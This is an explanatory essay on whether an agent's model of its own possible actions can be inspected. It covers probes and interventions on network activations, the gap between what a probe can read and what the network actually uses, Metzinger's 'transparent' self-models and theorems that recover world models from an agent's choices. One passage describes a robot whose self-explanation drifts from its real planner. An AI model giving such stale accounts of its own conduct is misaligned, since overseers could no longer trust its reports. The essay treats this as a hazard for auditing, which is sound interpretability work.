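# Transparent self-models in artificial agents: can an agent's model of its own possible actions be inspected?

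## Craik's idea and how to tell whether a self-model can be inspected

A self-model is a structure inside an agent that represents the agent's own body, abilities, dispositions or possible actions. A person who stops at a ditch and judges it too wide to jump relies on a self-model, because the judgement depends on how far she can jump as well as on the width of the ditch. Engineers have designed self-models for some robots. Neural networks may have formed their own during training, and researchers have begun to look for them.

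An agent's self-model is *inspectable* if an outsider can find the part of the agent that concerns its own possible actions and read it in terms that predict and explain what the agent does. "Transparent" would be the natural word, but the philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses it for a self-model that its owner cannot recognise as a model, which is close to the opposite.

### Craik's hypothesis

The idea that thinking runs on an internal model of this kind goes back to the Scottish psychologist and philosopher Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) started from the fact that thought can predict events. An engineer, for example, can work out whether a bridge will carry a train before anyone builds it. He translates the bridge into numbers or other symbols, reasons from those to further symbols, and then translates the result back, by building to the design or by checking that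 the prediction came true. His reasoning involves no physical bridge, but its result resembles the one a real test would have given.

Machines can go through the same three steps. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that combined oscillations of different frequencies, so that its output rose and fell as the tide would at a chosen place. It shared what Craik called a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it worked in the same way in the respects that mattered for the prediction, even though it looked nothing like a tide. Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with a relation-structure similar to that of the process it imitates. He hypothesized that the brain is such a system. The sense organs translate outside events into neural patterns, the patterns interact, and the outcome drives the muscles.

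Failures in a model do less harm than real ones. Shipbuilders tested a model of the *Queen Mary* in a tank because a bad hull costs less at that scale. Craik argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" in its head "of external reality and of its own possible actions" could likewise try out alternatives, choose the best, and react to a situation before it arises.

Successful prediction does not prove that such a model exists. Williams (2018), in *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, gives the example of a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings. The dog predicts, in a sense, but a stored association explains everything it does without a small-scale model. Williams takes Craik to mean something stronger, the ability to foresee the results of actions the organism has never tried. He connects this with a distinction in machine learning between "model-based" systems,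 which work out the consequences of an action, and "model-free" systems, which repeat what has worked before.

Craik writes of a model of both reality and the organism's own possible actions, but his chapter is almost entirely about reality. The tide, the bridge and the liner are all outside the predictor. He does not explain how the organism's own actions get into the model. They might enter as bare labels, so that the organism feeds "suppose I go left" into a model of the world and reads off the result. Or the model might include a body, with a size and a reach, that acts inside the modelled world, as in the version roboticists later built. The difference matters a good deal for inspection because the first version contains hardly any self to inspect.

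Craik acknowledged that any working model differs from its target and is therefore "bound somewhere to break down". If a self-model is inaccurate, an inspector who reads it correctly can predict the agent's choice and still be wrong about the outcome. Suppose a robot's self-model gives its width as 50 centimetres, but somebody has just strapped a wider tray to it. The inspector will learn from the self-model that the robot is about to enter a narrow corridor, but not that it will get stuck.

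### Five things a robot at a junction might have

A delivery robot comes to a junction in a warehouse. The left corridor is short but narrows after a bend, and the right one is long and wide. The robot turns right. An explanation of why could involve at least five different things, which writers on the subject often conflate. Even the most common term, "world model", has a meaning that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls surprisingly ambiguous.

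A *world model* is whatever the robot uses to predict how its surroundings will change. It covers, for example, where the corridors lead and which doors swing shut. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network reduces the camera image to the robot's position on a simplified floor plan and computes the robot's movements from that. The plan represents the robot itself only as a position.

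A *self-model* would also represent the robot's width, turning circle and remaining battery charge, and perhaps how often it misjudges doorways. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) treats the self-model as the component of an agent's world model that records the agent's capabilities, limits of knowledge and uncertainty. It rates this component as fragmentary in current agents built on language models.

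A *forward model* takes a state and a candidate action and predicts the next state. Given "at the junction" and "turn left", it returns "wedged at the bend". The prediction depends on facts about both the corridor and the robot, and *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) accordingly defines a forward model as predicting how both the body and the environment will change. An inverse model takes a desired state and returns the action that would bring it about. Inspecting the forward model alone would not reveal which way the robot will turn, because it can predict the result of either turn. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) similarly states that world models in general do not produce behaviour without some further mechanism for planning or control.

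A *plan* is a represented sequence of the robot's own future actions that influences what it does, such as turning right, going straight for thirty metres, then turning left at the loading bay. This is what an inspector most wants to find. A route that the robot displays on a screen but never consults represents future actions, but it isn't a plan because it doesn't influence what the robot does.

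Last, the robot may have none of this and run on a *bare policy*. *Physical AI* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from current evidence and a goal to an action. A bare policy does this without look-ahead, so a yellow stripe on the floor produces a right turn. The policy may still be excellent, because all the foresight may have been applied during training.

A robot that turns right at a junction may have weighed two paths, used a cached response or followed a local rule, such as tracking a stripe, and an observer sees the same turn in each case. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) begins from this problem. Further trials help somewhat. If workers widen the left corridor and update the map, a robot that looks ahead should switch at once, while one that follows the stripe will keep turning right. But Sion also points to an intermediate design, the successor representation, which stores predictions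 about which states tend to follow which. It can support flexible choices without simulating each route at the time, so flexible behaviour does not prove that the robot simulated anything, and settling the question eventually requires inspecting its internal workings.

### Activations, probes and interventions

If a programmer wrote the robot's planner by hand, she can easily inspect the plan, because it is a list in memory that she can print. A neural network has no such list. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by weights fixed during training, and passes the results to the next. The numbers it computes on the way from a given input to an output are its *activations*. Sion gave a language model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, small route puzzles that it answered with a single letter, A or B. For each puzzle, Sion recorded 62 lists of 5,376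 activations from the moment just before the answer. That is about 333,000 numbers, none of them labeled.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to find a chosen property in those numbers. To train one for the robot, they would run the robot through a thousand junctions and record the activations just before each turn, along with the direction it took. They would then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w · h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations, is positive before left turns and negative before right turns. The probe's accuracy on new junctions shows how well "left" and "right" can be decoded. A powerful enough probe can also succeed by memorising chance patterns in the data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore recommend a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels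 and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. If the difference is small, the original probe's success is weak evidence about the network.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose the robot's activations were just two numbers, that *h* is (3, 4) before a certain left turn, and that the probe's weights are (1, 0), with *b* at zero. The score is 3, which means left. Researchers can remove what the probe reads by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

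*h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w*

This gives (0, 4). The score is now zero, the second number is unchanged, and the researchers watch whether the robot still turns left. They can also transplant a value from one run to another. Suppose that at another junction the activations are (−2, 5) and the robot is about to go right. The researchers replace the −2 with the 3 from the earlier run and see whether the robot goes left instead. In a real network, the direction *w* involves thousands of numbers, so these changes are harder to make cleanly. Barez and colleagues warn that removing a property can leave traces of it behind or damage other properties. A useful control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen directions, because if the robot swerves after any damage at all, its swerving is not evidence about its plan.

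### Reading, causal use and coverage

With these tools one can put three separate demands on a supposed self-model.

The *reading* test is whether what researchers decode from the agent predicts its later actions better than outside evidence does. The comparison matters because someone with the floor plan and a log of the robot's past turns may predict 95 per cent of its choices without looking inside it. A probe that also scores 95 per cent would then add nothing to the prediction.

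Sion's experiments show how easily such a test can go wrong. Sion tried to decode a step on the route that the language model did *not* choose, which is a harder task. The first version of the target was useless because in all 300 pilot puzzles the right answer was tied to the smallest reward printed in the text, so a program that looked for the smallest number could have passed. With a better target and a test set that stayed sealed until the end, the probe got both puzzles of a matched pair right in 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs. Blind guessing among the six candidates would get about 2.8 per cent right, and a baseline that saw only some features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5 per cent. The probe clearly failed, but the result is weaker evidence about the language model, as Sion accepts, because later checks suggested that the instrument could not reliably identify even some labels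 printed in the puzzle.

A self-model passes the *causal use* test if changing the decoded content changes the action as predicted. If researchers write "left" into a robot's plan and it turns left, they have shown that the plan guides its movement. A robot that just stops when they overwrite its plan has only shown that they broke something. Barez and colleagues also require specificity, meaning that the change should affect the behaviour in question and leave unrelated behaviour alone. The test distinguishes an *action-guiding* self-model, which the agent uses to choose its actions, from an *explanatory* one, which only describes or justifies them.

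*Coverage* is how much of the behaviour passes through the self-model. Barez and colleagues measure it as the share of inputs on which intervening on a component has at least some minimum effect. If overwriting the plan redirects the robot at 30 junctions out of 100, and the yellow stripe determines its turn at the other 70, coverage is 0.3. An inspector who relies on the plan alone will predict the wrong turn at any of those 70 junctions where the plan and the stripe disagree. The figure depends on which junctions the researchers picked, and choosing junctions because the method works well there will inflate it. Coverage can also be underestimated, because a network may have a second pathway that takes over when the first is disturbed, so an intervention without effect does not prove that the component normally does nothing.

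### Why a readable plan may do no work

A self-model can pass the reading test with high marks and still fail the test of causal use. For example, an engineer could run a wire from the robot's steering circuit to a lamp on its roof, so that the lamp glows green before every left turn and red before every right turn. The lamp would predict the robot's turns perfectly, and earlier than any bystander could. But if the engineer forced the lamp to green before a right turn, the robot would still turn right, because the steering circuit drives both the lamp and the wheels, and the lamp has no effect on the wheels.

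Trained networks contain information that probes can read but that does not affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image-recognition networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count with high accuracy from the positions that corresponded to the objects, but swapping in activations from another image at those positions did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same swaps flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those positions. Poor probe accuracy therefore does not show that activations have no effect on the answer.

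Counting networks are very different from robots or agents, but a single clear case is enough to show that the inference can fail. Other work suggests that such cases are common. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a network's activations into separate features and found that many of the features a probe relied on worked mainly as readouts. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties from a network's representations and measured how much task performance suffered. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it.

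Plans add a difficulty, because information about the future is not always information about an intention. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that when researchers decode future content from a language model, they may have found only anticipation, or information that helps with the present prediction. Similarly, if the corridor ahead of the robot bends left, an activation that tracks the bend will predict a left turn very well, even though it is part of the robot's model of the building.

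A lamp can still be useful as an alarm, which only needs to go off at the right time. Barez and colleagues count auditing and early detection among the proper uses of probes, but they do not accept a probe's results as grounds for judging a system safe. The example shows why, since nobody can steer the robot using its lamp, and if later training cuts the wire, the lamp may keep glowing red and green with no connection to where the robot is heading.

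## Two opposite meanings of a "transparent" self-model

A lamp that signals a robot's next turn helps bystanders, whereas Metzinger's theory is about what the owner of a self-model can notice about the model while using it. In his sense, a self-model is "transparent" when its owner cannot recognise it as a model. This is independent of the engineer's sense, in which people can see how a machine works. A robot's self-model could be transparent in his sense even if its engineers can read it line by line.

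### Looking through the model

In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) distinguishes what a representation is about from the physical process that carries it. When someone looks at a book in her hands, the carrier is a process in her brain that is nothing like a book. She experiences only the book, not this process, much as someone at a window sees the garden and not the glass. Metzinger defines a conscious representation as transparent to the extent that the earlier stages of the processing behind it are unavailable to introspective attention. The person looking at the book, for example, cannot attend to the many steps her brain takes to get from light on the retina to the experience of a book.

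A representation is opaque to the extent that those stages are available. She can then recognise that her own mind constructed it, and so that it might be wrong. Deliberate thought is the standard example, because a person working through an argument knows that she is putting it together and may have made a mistake. Perception can become opaque too. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, describes someone who discovers that the book in her hands is a hallucination. She still sees it, but now experiences it as a product of her own visual system. In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that she is dreaming, and almost the whole world around her becomes opaque in this way.

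Many states fall between the extremes, and some move back and forth. *Dretske on transparency* (Metzinger, 2019) gives the example of a person who "just knows" that her partner is cheating on her. At first this feels like perceiving a fact about the partner. Then she begins to suspect that painful discoveries in her past have made her pathologically jealous, and the same feeling starts to seem like a product of her own mind. She may switch between the two for a long time.

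The theory applies the same distinction to the self. A person normally seems to experience her body directly, but on this account she is experiencing the content of a model that her brain keeps up to date. Metzinger concludes that there are no selves in the world, only organisms with self-models that they cannot recognise as models. He predicts that if a person's whole self-model became opaque, her sense of being someone would disappear. Lucid dreams do not test this prediction, because the dreamer knows she is dreaming but still feels entirely real to herself.

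A transparent self-model can be badly wrong. Metzinger recounts an experiment by the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran with a patient called Philip, who had lost his left arm but still felt it, frozen in an awkward position. Ramachandran placed a mirror so that the reflection of Philip's right arm appeared where the left one would have been, and asked him to move both arms. Philip felt the missing arm move for the first time in years. When he closed his eyes, it felt frozen again. Knowing that he had no left arm did not change what he felt.

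Metzinger calls the general condition *autoepistemic closure*, a built-in limit on what a system can learn about itself through attention. The system can still learn about itself through theory. A neuroscientist can believe, on excellent evidence, that her sense of her body is a model in her brain, but she cannot recognize it as a model by attending to it, and it will still feel like her body.

He offers some hypotheses about why brains work this way. The brain may activate representations too quickly for its slower monitoring processes to catch them being built. There may also have been no selection pressure to provide the missing information, since our ancestors needed to know that a wolf was nearby, not that their brains were representing one. He also suggests that transparency prevents a regress in which a system that modelled itself would have to model itself modelling itself, and so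 on until it used up its resources. The regress stops if the system takes its self-model for the real thing. These hypotheses give reasons why transparency would be useful to an organism, but they do not show that it evolved for those purposes.

### Objections and replies

Metzinger raises the worry that his account is circular, since he defines transparency as a property of conscious representations only and then lists it among the conditions that make a representation conscious. Opaque states are a further difficulty because they are conscious without meeting the condition. He replies that the right conditions depend on what one wants to explain. A theory of the ordinary experience of being someone must include a transparent self-model, while a theory that also covers selfless states, such as certain spiritual experiences and severe depersonalisation, may not have to. By 2019 he says outright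 that a state can be conscious without being transparent. This preserves his explanation of selfhood, but transparency is no longer a general condition for consciousness.

Metzinger also imagines an opponent who objects that the word "self-model" assumes a self. On this view, a machine that represents its own body has a model of a system, and calling it a model of a *self* adds nothing. Metzinger agrees that many machines already model themselves in this limited sense. He answers that a system-model gives rise to the experience of a self when it is transparent and the other conditions for conscious experience are also met. At least for machines, then, most of the explanation depends on those other conditions.

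The philosopher Josh Weisberg objected that Metzinger's theory "makes too much of the system phenomenal" (conscious). Metzinger had argued that a first-person perspective requires a conscious model of oneself as directed at some object, such as a cup one is about to grasp. Weisberg proposed that this model of the relation is unconscious, and that the self-model becomes conscious by being part of it. Jakub Limanowski and Raphaël Millière raised the objection with Metzinger in an interview, *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière, 2018). He granted that Weisberg was right to demand a basis in unconscious mechanisms and pointed to his earlier work with Vittorio Gallese on how the brain's motor system represents actions like grasping. His reply was only partial, and he admitted that he had not kept up with the research. The concession helps with inspection because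 researchers can look for an unconscious model of an agent and its goal without first deciding whether the agent is conscious.

*The Problem With Metzinger* attacks the claim that selves do not exist. It accepts that conscious experience arises from hidden processes, but argues that Metzinger assumed his conclusion before he looked at the data, by treating individuals as nothing more than their underlying processes and the effects they produce. The complaint has some force, because finding a self-model in a brain does not by itself show that the model represents nothing. Metzinger accepts that there is at least an organism for it to represent, and part of the dispute is about whether an organism should be called a "self". Whichever side is right, it remains an open question whether anyone can read the self-model.

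Metzinger has revised his view on one point. In 2009, he and the neuroscientist Olaf Blanke described a minimal form of selfhood, which consists in transparently experiencing oneself as located in space and time. In the 2018 interview, he says that nobody can verify by introspection that she has this experience, and he compares trying to do so to opening a refrigerator to check whether the light goes off when the door is shut. Deliberately turning her attention inward adds a sense of effort and of being the one who attends, so whatever she finds is no longer minimal. Scientists might one day establish the facts about this layer of the self from outside, with good predictive power, but the person herself could still never confirm them. An outsider could then, in principle, know more about part of a self-model than its owner can.

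### Holland's argument from Craik to Metzinger

In 2007 the roboticist Owen Holland connected this theory with the question Craik had left open about how an organism's possible actions get into its model. Holland suggested that interactions between a model of the agent and a model of the world might best represent these actions.

Suppose a robot has to reach a cup on a shelf. If "reach" is only a label, the robot needs a stored association between the label and its outcome at each shelf height. If the robot has a model of its arm, including its length, and a model of the shelf, including its height, it can simulate the two together to check whether the hand gets to the cup, even at a height it has never encountered. If someone fits a longer gripper, only the model of the agent has to change.

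Holland then suggested that the model of the agent in such an arrangement might be transparent in Metzinger's sense, and therefore might be a useful analogue of a conscious entity. The CRONOS project built a humanlike robot with both models to study the arrangement in operation.

An ordinary delivery robot cannot attend to any of its own processing, so it trivially cannot attend to the earlier stages of its self-model. If that were enough for transparency, almost every machine with a self-model would have a transparent one. Metzinger avoids this result by applying the term only to conscious representations and holding that unconscious ones are neither transparent nor opaque. To be conscious in his minimal sense, a representation must belong to a single model of the world that many of the system's capacities can draw on at once, and the system must experience its content as happening now.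 Running a model of an agent inside a model of a world does not guarantee either condition.

Holland made his claim cautiously, writing of what *might* be the case and of an *analogue* of a conscious entity, and he left the test to the completed robot. Metzinger accepts that an artificial system can have a self-model and that it can be entirely unconscious. Whether or not the robot is conscious, its design helps an inspector because it keeps the agent's representation of itself in a separate component from its representation of the world. The vacuum cleaner in the previous section represented itself only as a position on a floor plan, so an inspector could learn much less from its self-model.

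### The agent's view and the outsider's view

Engineers use "transparent" to mean either open to inspection or unnoticed by the user. Metzinger points out that in communication theory, a channel is transparent if it delivers the user's input unchanged and keeps the processing in between out of the user's way. An e-mail system, for example, can break a message into pieces, send them by different routes and reassemble them without the user noticing. This second meaning is close to Metzinger's own, but the first is the one that matters for checking and controlling a machine.

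Metzinger's definition covers only conscious states, so one has to loosen it to ask both questions of a machine. Metzinger says that opaque representations make the possibility of error available for attention, thought and the control of behaviour. The last of these can be tested in a robot. In this looser sense, a robot recognises its self-model as a model if it acts on the possibility that the model may be wrong.

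| | An outsider can read the model | An outsider cannot read the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cannot recognise it as a model** | A delivery robot that plans with a stored width of 50 centimetres and has no way to question the figure | A person's ordinary sense of her own body |
| **The agent can recognise it as a model** | A robot that keeps several candidate models of its body and acts to find out which is right | A person who privately suspects that her jealousy is a product of her past |

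The robot in the lower left is a real four-legged machine that Josh Bongard and colleagues built in 2006. According to Metzinger, it generates 15 candidate models of its own body, then chooses the movement about which their predictions disagree most, so that the result will show which candidates are wrong. The candidates are explicit, so its builders can examine them. Metzinger counts the robot's self-model as unconscious, so on his strict definition it is neither transparent nor opaque. It belongs in the lower row only on the looser test, and even that is debatable, because the robot's program treats the models as guesses but the robot itself may not represent them as guesses.

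The columns do not have to separate machines from people, although both examples on the left are machines and both on the right are people. A robot would belong on the right if it were steered by a neural network whose learned representation of the robot's width was spread across thousands of weights, where nobody had managed to find it. People can also move a little to the left. Metzinger reports a study by Peter Brugger and colleagues of a woman, AZ, who was born without forearms or legs but had felt phantom ones for as long as she could remember. She rated how vivid each part felt on a scale from 0 to 6, and her ratings were consistent between sessions. When the researchers magnetically stimulated her sensorimotor cortex, she felt sensations in her phantom fingers and hand. They had intervened on her self-model from outside, but they were far from reading it in enough detail to predict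 what she would do.

Progress on one question need not bring progress on the other. Printing out a robot's self-model gives the robot no new ability to doubt it, and a robot that learned to doubt its self-model could store its doubts in a form that nobody can decode. A seller who says a robot has a "transparent self-model" may have either meaning in mind, so a buyer can't assume from the phrase alone that anyone can audit the model.

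### Precision, and beliefs that cannot become opaque

Metzinger's definition relies on introspective attention without explaining how that attention works. Limanowski and Friston (2018) propose a mechanism in *'Seeing the Dark'*, based on *active inference*. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces its errors by either revising its predictions or acting on the world. Their key quantity is *precision*, a measure of how reliable a signal is, defined in statistics as one divided by the variance.

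The simplest case is a robot that combines its current estimate of its own width, *m*, with a new sensor reading, *s*. If their precisions are *p* and *q*, the new estimate is

*m′ = m + (q / (p + q)) (s − m)*

Suppose the robot's estimate is 50 centimetres, with a precision of 3, and someone straps on a tray, so that a touch sensor now reads 60. If the sensor has a precision of 1, the estimate moves a quarter of the way towards the reading, to 52.5, and if it has a precision of 9, the estimate moves three quarters of the way, to 57.5.

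A robot could apply this formula with both precisions fixed at the factory. It would weigh its evidence sensibly but have no representation of how reliable the evidence was. Limanowski and Friston are interested in systems that also infer the precision of their own signals. Higher levels predict how reliable the signals at lower levels will be and adjust the influence of those signals accordingly. They argue that this top-down control amounts to introspective attention and lets a system experience a representation as opaque. The control takes computational effort, which would explain why conscious states are transparent by default.

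To qualify under this proposal, a robot would need several levels of processing, with a higher one that predicts when a particular source of information about the robot is likely to mislead and changes how much weight that source gets. After loading, for example, it might predict that its stored width is out of date and rely on its touch sensors instead. Reporting its width as "50 centimetres, plus or minus 2" would not be enough, because confidence in the final belief doesn't count. Limanowski and Friston note that attending harder to a hallucination does not necessarily make it seem any more or less real. The automatic adjustments by which neurons adapt to the contrast of a scene also change precision, but they don't count either, because no higher level has to predict them.

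On this account, an agent's beliefs about what it is doing can never become opaque. An active-inference agent selects among *policies*, which in this theory are sequences of actions rather than the mappings from evidence to action described in the previous section. Each policy already includes expectations about how precise the resulting signals will be. To assign a precision to the policy itself, the agent would need another policy, and then another for that one, without end. Limanowski and Friston give the example of a rapid eye movement. The brain suppresses the blur that the movement would otherwise cause, and a person who has committed to the movement cannot reverse the suppression until she selects another action. They conclude that beliefs about one's own actions are necessarily transparent, because those beliefs direct attention and so cannot be objects of it.

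This bears on Craik's phrase about an organism's "own possible actions". If the argument is right, an agent may be able to question what it perceives and much of what it believes about itself, but it cannot in the same way question its belief about what it is now doing. The argument does not rule out an outsider reading that belief. A programmer who built an agent on these principles would have to represent the candidate policies somewhere for the agent to compare them, and she could print them out. She could then inspect beliefs that the agent necessarily could not question.

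The regress may prove less than Limanowski and Friston want. It shows that checking has to stop somewhere, but a designer could add a second level that rates the policies of the first, leaving only the second unexamined. Limanowski and Friston could reply that the rating is itself a mental action and so belongs to the current policy. This is hard to settle without a working model, and they describe their proposal as an initial attempt that researchers might test by combining virtual reality with brain imaging. Metzinger discusses the proposal favourably but conditionally. If it is right, he says, the human mind contains beliefs that its architecture prevents from ever becoming opaque. He rejects Friston's further view that consciousness always involves self-consciousness.

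### Models that answer questions about oneself

An agent that can talk also needs a source for its answers about itself. In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Marvin Minsky defined a model as something a person can use to answer questions about something else. A person can use her model of herself to say how tall she is, but to say what sort of thing she is, or how her mind works, she has to consult a model of that model. Minsky thought this was why people so readily say that they consist of a mind and a body. Their models of the world have separate parts for physical and psychological things, and their answer describes this division in their models.

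The delivery robot could answer "How wide are you?" by looking up the width its planner uses. But to answer "How do you choose your route?", unless it can examine its own planner, it will need a separate description of how the planner works. That description may be wrong even when the planner works perfectly.

Miller, writing on explanation, calls an explanatory self-model of this kind a "model of self". Such a model can stop matching whatever guides the agent's actions. If the robot's stored width is wrong, the robot hits a doorframe, and somebody corrects the figure. But suppose that, according to its explanatory model, the robot always takes the shortest route, and an engineer then changes the planner to avoid crowded corridors. The robot will drive as well as before and keep giving the old explanation. No collision will reveal the mistake, because the robot doesn't use its explanation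 to drive.

People can be wrong about themselves in a similar way. Metzinger describes Anton-Babinski syndrome, in which patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex consistently deny that they are blind. Their behavior shows all the signs of blindness, but they confabulate about what they experience. He cites the syndrome as evidence against the traditional idea that people cannot be mistaken about the contents of their own minds. It also suggests that asking an agent questions may be an unreliable way to inspect it, because these patients are not lying, and a more careful interview would only produce the same account.

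## What theorems say about models of one's own actions

An inspector who doubts an agent's account of itself can study its choices instead. Several theorems give conditions under which an agent that chooses well must have a model of what its actions do. When those conditions hold, the inspector knows that the agent has such a model before she examines its internals. There are also older arguments that no agent can model itself completely, because its model would have to include the choice it is about to make.

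### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that nobody can control a system well without modelling it. Their setup has a system *S*, a regulator *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. For a robot that has to keep a steady speed on ramps, *S* is the slope, *R* is the motor power and *Z* is the speed. They assume that each state of the system occurs with a fixed probability, and they call regulation successful if it minimises the entropy of the outcome:

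*H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)*

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. If the robot has two speeds and each occurs half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of them occurs 90 per cent of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

According to the theorem, the simplest regulator with minimal entropy follows a fixed rule, *R = h(S)*, so the robot always uses the same power on the same slope. If it sometimes used a power that gave one speed and sometimes a power that gave another on the same slope, shifting probability towards the speed that is more common overall would lower the entropy, so the robot would not be optimal. All the powers that an optimal robot uses on a given slope must therefore produce the same speed, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the entropy. Conant and Ashby count the rule *h* as a model because it maps the system's states to the regulator's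 actions. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

But *h* can be a very poor model. A robot whose rule is to brake on every slope always has a speed of zero, so the entropy of its speed is zero and it regulates perfectly by this definition. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they dismissed these as unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" its author has seen on any mathematics paper, since people who make a model normally try to reconstruct the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* adds that the theorem's premises are unlikely to hold in real settings.

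The model described by the theorem also leaves out most of the agent. In Conant and Ashby's example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, the system being modelled includes the bird and the gun but not whatever is in the hunter's brain, so even on a generous reading, the brain does not model itself.

Control engineers have a stricter result for linear systems, the *internal model principle*, which Francis and Wonham formalised in 1976. Under this principle, a controller that cancels a disturbance completely, and keeps doing so when the machine's characteristics drift a little, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Suppose the robot is on a long ramp and its controller adds power in proportion to the current shortfall in speed. Some shortfall must remain, because without it there would be no extra power. A controller that keeps a running total of past shortfalls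 can eliminate the shortfall. The total stops growing when the shortfall reaches zero, and by then it is large enough to maintain the power needed. Here the process that generates the disturbance is a constant slope, and the copy is a stored number that stays constant unless an error changes it.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both results define "internal model" so loosely that they cover systems that do not use one. An inspector who read the running total would learn how hard the robot was working against the ramp but would find no prediction about any action the robot might take.

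Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker version of the slogan in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They show that an observer can interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having a model, but the model may be trivial, and it depends partly on the observer's interpretation rather than on the agent alone. This removes the counterexamples, but it gives an inspector no reason to expect to find a model inside the agent.

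### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume a more demanding kind of competence and derive a more useful model. Their environment has a finite number of states. An agent that takes action *a* in state *s* arrives in state *s′* with probability *P*, and these probabilities never change. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

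A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the loading bay, then unload", and may offer alternatives. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. An agent is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its *failure rate* δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, the agent's probability of achieving each goal up to depth *n* must be at least 80 per cent of the highest probability any agent could reach.

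Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent's choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability, with an error of at most

*|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

The estimates together make up a forward model, and they improve as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals.

Suppose the delivery robot gets through the narrow bend without touching the wall 35 per cent of the time, and can come back and try again after each attempt. An inspector who does not know this figure offers the robot a choice of two goals, getting through cleanly at most *k* times in 20 tries or more than *k* times. The robot has to attempt the bend properly each time, so the number of clean passes is a matter of chance. The two goals require different first moves, so the inspector can see which it chose without waiting for the 20 tries. She repeats the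 question for each *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* clean passes | Chance of more than *k* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.8% | 88.2% | more than 4 |
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% | at most 8 |

A perfect robot switches to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches 7, so the inspector estimates the probability as 7/20, or 0.35. This matches the true probability exactly, but partly by luck, because 20 tries can only produce estimates in steps of 0.05. A less reliable robot might switch too early, at 6. Its chance of success would then be 41.7 per cent instead of 58.3 per cent, or about 71 per cent of the best possible chance. A failure rate of 0.2 rules this out, but a failure rate of 0.3 allows it, and the inspector might then get 6/20, or 0.30. Twenty tries make a goal of depth 41, for which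 the theorem allows an error of nearly 0.13.

The theorem does not cover all agents. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a *myopic* agent, whose goals concern only the state it reaches next, need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Such an agent has to identify which action is most likely to bring about its goal state, but not how likely. If every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. Imperfect agents may also have no information about rare transitions. The theorem does not apply to a robot that follows a yellow stripe unless the robot can also meet many different long-horizon goals.

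Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. For the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 to 0.031 as the training data increased. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so the procedure may work under weaker assumptions than the proof requires. But these agents planned with an explicit world model. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone, but it is not evidence that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

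### Extensions to imperfect and partly blind agents

Real agents often randomise and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, as long as the failure rate is below one half. Randomising makes the switch less sharp. In Cifuentes's example, which also has a probability of 0.35 and 20 tries, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 may stop favouring "more than *k*" after *k* = 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate can range from 0.25 to 0.35.

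Cifuentes also proved that much simpler questions are enough for agents that do not randomise. The inspector can ask whether the robot would rather get through cleanly once or fail *m* times in a row. If the robot's success rate is 0.35, the probability of two failures in a row is 0.42 and of three is 0.27, so it prefers two failures to one clean pass and one clean pass to three failures. From these two answers, the inspector can infer that the rate is between 0.318 and 0.382.

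Cifuentes's result for partly blind agents is less impressive than it sounds. It covers even an agent that cannot tell any two states apart, because the goals refer to the real states of the world. After its first move, the agent can pursue such a goal by acting at random, and it may achieve the goal without knowing. It needs to understand the probability only to make that first move. He points out that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

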